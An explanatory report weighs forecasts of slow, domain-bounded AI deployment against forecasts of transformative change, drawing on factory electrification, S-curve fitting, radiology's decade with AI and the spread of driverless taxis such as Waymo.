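# Will AI deployment be gradual and confined to some domains, or transformative? The forecasts and the evidence

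## What the forecast claims and how it can be tested

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to enter workplaces slowly and unevenly, and to stay within certain kinds of work, because costs, energy supply, rules and the habits of organisations hold it back. Others extrapolate from AI systems' rapid gains on tests and predict broad economic change within years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, where they argue that the large effects will take decades. The second view appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario also published in 2025, in which AI takes over its own development within a few years.

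The two camps are often predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes when a capability first exists, when ordinary products and workflows use it, and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In a 2023 survey cited in the study, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that all labour would be automated by 2116. The wording of the questions probably explains some of that 69-year gap, but full automation also requires somebody to put the machines to work.

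### Three claims in one forecast

"Slow, uneven and confined" contains three predictions about deployment, which here means the regular use of AI in real work or services. Deployment is *gradual* if it trails what AI can do by decades rather than years, so that people and institutions have time to adjust. It is *uneven* if some industries, firms or countries are far ahead of others. It is *domain-bounded* if it stays within certain tasks, occupations, places or conditions and has little effect outside them.

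Adoption can be slow, uneven or bounded without having the other two properties. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as fast and very uneven. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, including more than half the population in some countries, but the share across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America was probably below 10 per cent. Adoption could also be fast and bounded, for example if AI took over the translation of routine documents in two years and then went no further. The history of factories shows that electricity spread slowly but had no such boundary.

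*Transformative* means having economy-wide effects on growth, work or institutions comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, with no deadline. Deployment can therefore be gradual and still be transformative eventually, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge when they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. The forecast that AI will be transformative does conflict with the forecast that it will be confined to some domains, though a system that was good only at AI research might still change every other field through the systems it helped to build.

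### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages between a laboratory result and a change in the economy: invention (a new method that makes AI more capable), innovation (a product built on the method), adoption (a person or organisation's decision to use the product) and diffusion (the spread of the technology and the changes in work around it). Narayanan's slides for a talk on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage its own example, measure and speed limits, roughly as follows.

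| Stage | Example | Usual measure | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of whether users work better with it | The gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Safety, and the time people need to learn |
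| Adaptation | Services tailored closely to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The stages run at different speeds because different people control them. A laboratory can release a better model worldwide over the internet in a day. A hospital or bank then has to buy it, connect it to old software, decide who checks its output and rewrite some job descriptions, none of which the laboratory can do for it. Measures of one stage can also mislead readers about the next. Narayanan compares an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI with another that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Someone who saw only the first figure would think adoption was much further along than it was.

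### The electrified factory

The usual precedent for a long delay is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David compared with computing in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machinery to probably 1883. At the end of that decade, electric motors still made up well under 0.5 per cent of the mechanical power capacity of American manufacturing. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) puts the electrified share at roughly 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts it at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

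The way factories distributed power explains the delay. A steam engine turned metal shafts along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines below. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running. The first owners to buy electric motors put one where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms. From the mid-1890s, manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The big gains came only with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

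Productivity grew faster after the reorganisation. For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output per combined unit of labour and capital) had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. David and Wright find that it grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, and that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They attribute the delay largely to old steam-powered factories that still worked and were not profitable to replace. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914. David's 1990 article, quoted at length in Pethokoukis's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), adds that industry had to build up a body of architects and engineers who knew how to design the new kind of plant. Other changes also contributed to the faster growth of the 1920s: mass immigration had ended, industrial wages had risen by half or more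 relative to prices, and firms were investing heavily.

Electrification was slow and uneven, but it was not confined to a few industries. Clothing, textiles and printing led because they valued cleanliness and steady speed. An observer in 1890 who looked at where the motors were could have concluded, quite wrongly, that electric power suited only printing and a few other trades.

The dates of electrification are a poor guide to AI. British industry started later, copied a mature technology and had caught up with American factories by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright explicitly warn against using the dynamo's history to predict the path of computing, because that path depends on decisions nobody has yet made. The mechanism does carry over, so if the gains from AI require work to be reorganised, they will arrive only as fast as that happens.

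### Trend lines and S-curves

An *extrapolation forecast* extends a measured trend into the future, either in a straight line or at a constant growth rate. The best-known AI example uses a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, which means the horizon grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. The forecaster then extends that line.

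Sceptics reply that growth in the real world bends. The standard picture is the S-curve, which rises faster and faster, passes a midpoint and flattens towards a ceiling. Its commonest form is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date of the midpoint, when y has reached half of L. The curve comes from a simple rule about growth at each moment:

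dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the rule reduces to dy/dt = k · y, which is exponential growth. A logistic curve grows at 99 per cent of the exponential rate when it is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, and at 90 per cent of that rate when it is at 10 per cent of its ceiling. Ordinary noise in the data easily hides a difference of that size.

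Early data points therefore help estimate k much more than L. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Below that point, even unlimited perfect measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. In practice, estimates of L tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, notes that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows. One S-curve forecast from July 2020 put the eventual worldwide total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million; by September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher.

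AI has already provided one such test. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data on 15 leading models and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The curve's squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's, though the two fits had minimised different quantities. A second model, which multiplied one S-curve for basic ability by another for the newer "reasoning" training, tracked METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. They presented this work as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, but to their credit it was specific enough to be proved wrong, and it was. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to much longer tasks. Some capabilities were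 still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The logistic curve had therefore forecast worse than the exponential despite fitting the earlier data better. This doesn't show that extrapolation is reliable in general, because an exponential also fits the early part of an S-curve well until the curve bends. Nor does the result apply to every kind of work, since the same update found models weaker where success takes judgment.

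Deployment also follows S-curves, and the three claims concern different parameters of the formula. "Slow" is a claim about the growth rate, k. "Uneven" means that k and the midpoint, t₀, differ between industries. "Confined" is a claim about the ceiling, L. A few years of deployment data can therefore test the first two claims fairly well but the third hardly at all. Judging whether AI will stay within its present domains requires examining whatever might be imposing the ceiling.

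### The brakes, and whether AI can release them

Five things commonly keep deployment behind capability:

- A system that gets a task right nine times in ten may still need a person to check all ten.
- AI has to cost less than whatever it replaces, and its data centres need electricity that the local grid may not have.
- Licensing laws reserve some work for qualified people, and somebody has to answer for a machine's mistakes.
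- Firms must redesign jobs, procedures and old software before a new tool saves them much.
- Customers, workers and voters can refuse AI, or block the buildings that house it.

The main counter-argument is that capable enough AI may itself remove these causes of delay. An AI system might write the software that connects it to a firm's old records, train the staff, draft the regulatory filings and find ways to lower its own running costs, whereas a dynamo could not redesign the factory around it. Sarma and colleagues allow for this possibility and add that customers need no new plant to use software. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A company founded around AI also has no older, still usable equipment to write off.

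The argument is stronger if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect inside one leading developer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. METR's estimate is not firm, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it could be read in several ways. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts the feedback loop but notes that frictions usually slow such growth into an S-curve, and that nobody yet knows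 at what point this would happen in AI research.

If the loop is real and strong, it would directly affect reliability and cost, and it could shorten much of the work of reorganisation. It would have less effect on law, liability and public opposition, because a licensing board can keep its rule however good the model becomes. Rivals who have dropped the rule may put pressure on the board, but political change moves at its own pace. The counter-argument is therefore most convincing for lightly regulated work done on computers, and least convincing where the obstacle is getting permission.

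### What would count against each side

Four questions help test the forecasts against evidence in any occupation or industry. What did forecasters predict, and by when? What could AI do at the time, in tests or demonstrations? How widely did people use it in regular work? Which obstacles kept slowing deployment, and which stopped doing so? The last question matters most because slow deployment up to December 2026 is poor evidence by itself. It is consistent both with a forecast of change over decades and with a forecast of abrupt change in 2027. Work in which AI became capable years ago, or improved very suddenly, is more informative because we can see how each obstacle affected deployment as capability rose.

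The gradual forecast would be in doubt if AI took over a large part of an occupation's work within a few years of becoming able to do it, and if employment or output per hour changed as a result. Economy-wide productivity growth anywhere near that of American factories in the 1920s would refute it. The domain-bounded forecast fails if deployment keeps spreading past the predicted limits, from tasks whose answers a computer can check to tasks whose answers it cannot, or from easy conditions to hard ones. Uneven deployment would do little to support a forecast that predicted it, because nearly every technology has spread unevenly.

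Extrapolation forecasts can fail in two ways. The capability trend may flatten well before the date the forecast depends on, or it may continue for years while use in the same line of work hardly grows because of an obstacle that better models don't remove. The second failure would be more damaging because it would mean that AI's capabilities don't predict how the economy uses it.

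## Radiology: the 2016 prediction that AI would replace the specialist

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, looked like early candidates for replacement by AI because the images are digital and many of the questions they face have definite right answers. AI became good at parts of the work early, so radiology offers ten years of evidence on how a profession uses capable AI.

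### The prediction and the advice

On 27 October 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, spoke on a panel at a Creative Destruction Lab conference in Toronto on the economics of machine learning. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

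Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates the prediction in this statement from the advice. The prediction is a technical one, that AI will diagnose from images without human help. The advice to stop training radiologists also assumes that diagnosis is nearly the whole job, that hospitals will be free to use the software without a doctor, and that the number of scans will stay roughly the same. These further assumptions lay outside Hinton's field.

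Andrew Ng, another leading AI researcher, had a similar view to Hinton's. He told The Economist that a specialised radiologist might be in more danger from machines than his own executive assistant, according to Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*. Radiologists mostly disagreed. A month after Hinton spoke, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital predicted that AI would augment the profession, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016), a report from the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting.

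Hinton revised his forecast in May 2025. He told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports his new prediction that a radiologist and an AI system will interpret most medical images together.

### Ten years later

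A young doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, but demand for radiologists grew. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. The average radiologist earned $571,000 that year, up 9 per cent, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists had grown by about 10 per cent in a decade.

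Pay is the most informative of these measures. The number of training places limits the supply of radiologists, so weaker demand could leave employment unchanged for years, but it should lower pay.

Hinton's technical prediction did better. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. It took less than a second per scan and ran on a consumer graphics card. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI. About three-quarters were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

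Still, the prediction failed as most people understood it. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took it to mean that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, leaving aside legal requirements for a doctor. That date has passed, and most of the products are still built for one question about one type of image. Deployment is also more limited than the number of devices suggests. Only about half of American radiologists use AI at all. In a 2025 survey, just 19 per cent of respondents who had begun to pilot or deploy AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

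### Good test scores, weaker results in hospitals

Deena Mousa, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published by Works in Progress, that the prediction has not come true partly because the software performs worse in hospitals than in tests. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and know which one to use on each scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of the models but only a minority of American scans.

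A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which use different equipment and record data differently. Many developers never check for this. Among models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent were tested on data from a single hospital. Training sets also leave out blurred or dark images and cases on which experts disagreed, so the models learn mainly from easy cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because the metal leaves bright streaks on the image.

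Some of these obstacles may be temporary. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported that the journal *Science* had published a general-purpose medical imaging model from Alibaba (*诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊*). With one model that covered many organs, radiologists would not have to choose between dozens, though it could still be less accurate at some hospitals than at others.

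Radiologists had already had one such disappointment, with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (X-rays of the breast). In trials in the 1990s, radiologists who used this "computer-aided diagnosis" outperformed radiologists working alone. The FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 per cent of the country's mammograms.

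The benefit never appeared in ordinary clinics. Researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 200,000 women at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington, covering 1998 to 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors carried out 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Other researchers found that the software led clinics to call back 10 per cent more patients without detecting more cancers, whereas a second human reader found more cancers with slightly fewer callbacks. Medicare stopped paying the supplement in 2018.

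The doctors seem to have trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, breast specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same films without prompts identified 68 per cent. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The problem has persisted with newer AI. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI gave them a wrong answer. This also counts against Hinton's advice, because, as Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

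The mammography episode is awkward for both sides of the wider debate. It supports the sceptics' view that test results are a poor guide to usefulness, but the tool was deployed quickly. A $7 payment helped it reach three-quarters of American mammography within 12 years of its approval, even though it had no proven benefit, so high adoption doesn't show that a product works.

### Who signs the report

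American regulators approve software that assists a radiologist far more readily than software that works alone. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show the FDA that it matches tools already on the market, because a licensed physician still reads the scan and signs the report. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the software will reject any scan it cannot read reliably, such as a blurred one or one from an unusual machine. The FDA is stricter with autonomous tools because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. A developer who retrains an approved model must seek approval again, so the products on sale lag behind the best current systems.

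IDx-DR is one of the few products cleared to operate autonomously. It examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes, a task radiologists don't perform. The patient must be an adult who has not already been diagnosed with this damage, and the clinic must supply two images of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils an image, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

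Approval doesn't settle who pays for mistakes. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts. Mousa found that standard insurance contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR addressed this by promising to reimburse clinics for damages from its software's errors, provided they follow the FDA label exactly. Payment for the scan is another obstacle, because Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) reimburse a radiology study only if a licensed physician performs the final read.

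Gans notes that the insurers have a real reason for caution. A careless radiologist harms patients one at a time, while a faulty model can repeat its error in every hospital that uses it. Better models and a longer record of their mistakes might eventually let insurers price that risk. Medicare's rule, however, applies no matter how accurate the software becomes.

### Reading time and the demand for scans

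Mousa also argues that reading images is only part of the job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent 36 per cent of their time on it and the rest on other work, including supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over the reading, she suggests, radiologists might do more of this other work.

A reader who commented on her article rightly objected that the 36 per cent figure understates the share of time a typical radiologist spends reading images. Talking to colleagues took only 17.8 per cent of the time in the study. Much of the rest went to teaching or to interventional radiology, which uses live images to guide procedures inside the body, and many radiologists do neither. The study also counted meals and personal time as part of the working day.

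How much this matters depends on how good the AI is. Suppose a radiologist spends a share s of their time reading, and AI saves a fraction f of that reading time. Each scan then takes 1 − s·f times as much of a radiologist's time as before. Hospitals will need the same number of radiologists only if the number of scans grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s·f). The table gives the required growth for the 2012 figure and for an illustrative 70 per cent, assuming the other work grows in step with the scans.

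| Share of time spent reading | Growth in scans needed if AI halves reading time | Growth needed if AI does all the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 22% | 56% |
| 70% | 54% | 233% |

Demand also grew on a roughly similar scale after hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT within a year of the change. After digitisation, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 to 38 hours for patients discharged from emergency departments and from 84 to 35 hours for patients admitted to hospital. Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common, and imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes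 cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Mousa reports that no radiologists were laid off.

Cheaper reading and faster scanners both contributed. More recently, an ageing population and wider insurance coverage have helped keep radiologists busy, and their caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025.

Growth of 60 per cent would be enough in three of the table's four cases, but far too little in the fourth, where reading is most of the job and AI does all of it. Digitisation also differed from AI in that every digital image still needed a human reader. If software can read the additional scans by itself, more scans need not mean more work for radiologists. Cheap reading may not produce many more scans either, because the scanners need people to operate them. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*,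 estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have.

### Screening, replacement and diagnosis in 2026

AI has come closest to taking over radiologists' reading work in breast screening. In some European programmes, two radiologists independently examine every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 past examinations from Norway's national programme. The researchers estimated that if a commercial AI model had read every scan first and passed only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, human reading would have fallen by about 70 per cent and the programme would have missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected. A study of old scans can't show how radiologists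 would behave if they knew that the AI had flagged every case they saw, and the earlier mammography software failed because of how people used it.

Some hospital leaders think only the rules prevent AI from replacing radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Seth quotes and disputes him in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients*. Seth argues that without a radiologist, nobody is clearly accountable for a missed diagnosis, since the companies that sell the software disclaim responsibility. He adds that the savings would be small, because radiologists' salaries make up less than 1 per cent of hospital operating costs. Katz has a budget to balance and Seth works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so both have an interest in the answer.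 Katz's claim is plausible for screening mammograms, which involve one main question about a standard kind of image, and the Norwegian results give it some support. It is much less plausible for a complex CT scan, which requires assessing many organs at once.

Seth also maintains that AI lacks judgment, by which he means the ability to weigh uncertain findings against a patient's history. A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, which the company announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), makes that harder to believe. The system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors working on a case together. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it decides what to ask the patient, chooses tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. Earlier medical models typically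 received all the information at once.

Microsoft tested the system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it diagnosed 83 per cent correctly. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that general physicians diagnosed 36 per cent correctly with textbooks and internet searches, and 22 per cent without. On a set of emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

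The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because specialists or whole teams would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft has arranged a clinical study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Given what happened with mammography, that study will be more informative than another high score. But the benchmark result already weakens the idea that AI will only recognise patterns in images and leave the reasoning to doctors.

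### How far the lesson extends to other jobs

Gans treats radiology as a canary in a coal mine. If radiologists had lost their jobs, the cause might have been something other than AI. But they seemed to be at clear risk and are thriving, so in his view people in other jobs can be somewhat more confident that AI won't displace them.

That reasoning fails if radiologists have protections that most other workers lack. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, an online essay, argues that they do, because patients can legally hire only a doctor to do the work, insurers pay for the doctor's labour, and a hospital that replaced its radiologists would probably face lawsuits. The essay cites a random sample of ten AI radiology products. Patients could not legally use any of them. Only one had a billing code, and a hospital could charge for it only in combination with human work.

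These protections explain much of why hospitals haven't replaced radiologists, but they explain less well why AI hasn't made radiologists far more productive. A doctor who read twice as many scans with AI's help could still sign every report, and hospitals with unfilled posts would have good reason to buy such a tool even without a billing code. Yet about half of American radiologists don't use AI at all, and a founder of Rad AI estimates that the company's own product saves close to an hour per shift. Narrow, unreliable products and the time it takes to check them explain the limited gains better than the law does.

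Mousa contrasts radiology with content moderation, where machines make 94 per cent of decisions on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram. Nobody needs a licence to remove a post, and a wrong decision usually does the platform little harm. Radiology is therefore a better guide to other licensed professions where mistakes have serious consequences, such as law, than to customer service or other lightly regulated screen work. Even for those professions, the evidence from radiology's first decade with AI covers only software that could do parts of the job, so it does not show how long the rules would survive once software could do nearly all of it.

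## Driverless cars: from promises of general use to service in selected cities

American radiologists still read scans and sign the reports, whatever software their hospitals use. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so it tests whether a machine can do a whole job in public, where a mistake can kill someone. Ten years ago, several companies expected driverless cars to be common by about 2020. By the end of October 2026, Americans could hail a driverless taxi in 15 cities.

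### The promises

Engineers grade automated driving by level. A level 4 car drives itself without needing a person to take over, but only in certain places and weather. A level 5 car could go anywhere a human driver could. No company claims to have reached level 5, although early publicity often described a family car that came close to it and would take its owner to any address.

| Company and date | Promise | What happened |
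|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A car without steering wheel or pedals, in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021 | Ford never launched it, and its driverless-car partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022; GM halted the service in 2023 and disbanded Cruise in 2024 |
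| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front seat |

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has collected 20 forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he reports that 18 had passed their target dates and none had come true, even late. Brooks is a committed sceptic and chose the sample himself, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a record of none out of 18.

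Tesla kept making optimistic forecasts after missing these dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the Austin fleet would grow from about 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year. By November, Tesla planned only to double the fleet. Musk also named six more cities where Tesla would start service in 2025, but it opened in none of them that year.

### A sceptic's forecasts, scored

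Brooks published his own forecasts on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than". He expected a driverless taxi with fixed stops and restrictions on weather and hours no earlier than 2021, and services in 50 of the 100 largest American cities no earlier than 2028. He expected a taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area, as Uber does, no earlier than 2032. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time.

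Brooks was too cautious about the last of these. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had a San Francisco service that looked and felt like the one he had described, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He still doesn't count this as a miss, because remote staff help the cars out of difficulty and the cars are more limited than human drivers in where they stop. After two dozen rides in 2025, he complained that Waymo rarely dropped him right at his house.

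The first excuse, that the cars rely on remote helpers, has since weakened. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from mid-2026, Brooks agreed to count services with remote helpers towards his 50-city forecast. They should then count for the 2032 forecast as well, which would leave the cars' awkward stopping places as the only reason not to call that forecast wrong.

He was also too optimistic at least once. He expected that between 2027 and 2031 a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable district to reserve it for driverless cars. By mid-2026 he knew of no city, except perhaps Singapore, that had considered the idea.

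A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the date given, so a long list of them will score well in any field where products run late. The 50-city forecast is a better test because a well-funded company is trying to expand as fast as it can. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports 15 American cities with Waymo service and 15 more cities that the company lists as next. The current 15 already exceed the ten Brooks expected by the end of 2026. Even if the other 15 all opened in 2027, the total would be 30, and his 50-city forecast would hold.

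### Why the last errors cost the most

Most driving is repetitive, and a car that handles ordinary traffic well is impressive in a demonstration. The remaining errors come from situations that are individually rare and have little in common, so engineers can't fix them all at once.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a problem that a test with ten cars would not have revealed, because it arose from the size of Waymo's fleet. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote employee a request for confirmation first. That had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions. Waymo paused the service and then changed its software to take account of large outages.

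Brooks once stood in front of an empty Waymo on his steep street to stop it squeezing past a delivery lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out. The car tried three times to pass. Brooks argues that a human driver would have seen that the lorry was going to leave uphill, and would have turned round. He infers that a remote worker eventually redirected the car.

How often the cars need help from staff matters because paying those staff reduces the savings from having no driver. Brooks repeated a common belief that the cars need help every few miles. Figures that Waymo files with California's regulator point to a much lower rate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, which is about one every 200 miles. The count covers stops, so it may omit advice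 that staff give to a moving car, but the gap between the two rates is large. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

The safety standard is far stricter than for most software. An office program that fails once in a thousand uses may be perfectly good, and its maker can repair it next week. A car that crashed once every thousand miles would be off the road in a day. Proving that a car is safe enough is slow too, because fatal crashes are so rare. Suppose a car's true rate is p deaths per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then about e^(−pn). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than p, a company needs

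e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, and so n ≥ 3/p.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the required mileage, and a major change to the software might mean that safety had to be demonstrated again. Waymo, which grew out of a project Google started in 2009, passed 300 million autonomous miles only around October 2026, when Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026) reported the total.

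Operators limit these risks by restricting where the cars go. A *geofenced* service runs only inside a boundary drawn on a digital map, and the app will not accept a trip to an address outside it. Before opening in a new place, Waymo maps the streets and then tests its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to do this in a German city. Waymo then opens the service to the public in stages. In San Diego and Tampa, it began admitting people from a waiting list at the start of September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone in the two cities could ride.

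Chatbots spread much faster than driverless cars partly because companies selling AI software don't have to map and test each area. That work does not set a fixed limit on expansion, though. In late October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles in five markets within about a week. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes a Los Angeles zone that now extends down the coast to Torrance and a Nashville zone that now reaches the zoo.

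### Fast growth, tiny share

Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet numbers, so outsiders estimate them. The table combines figures that Brooks quoted for August 2025 with Bloomberg's figures for September 2026, cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026).

| Area | Cars, August 2025 | Cars, September 2026 | Area served, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 800 | over 1,200 | over 860 km² |
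| Los Angeles | 500 | over 900 | over 310 km² |
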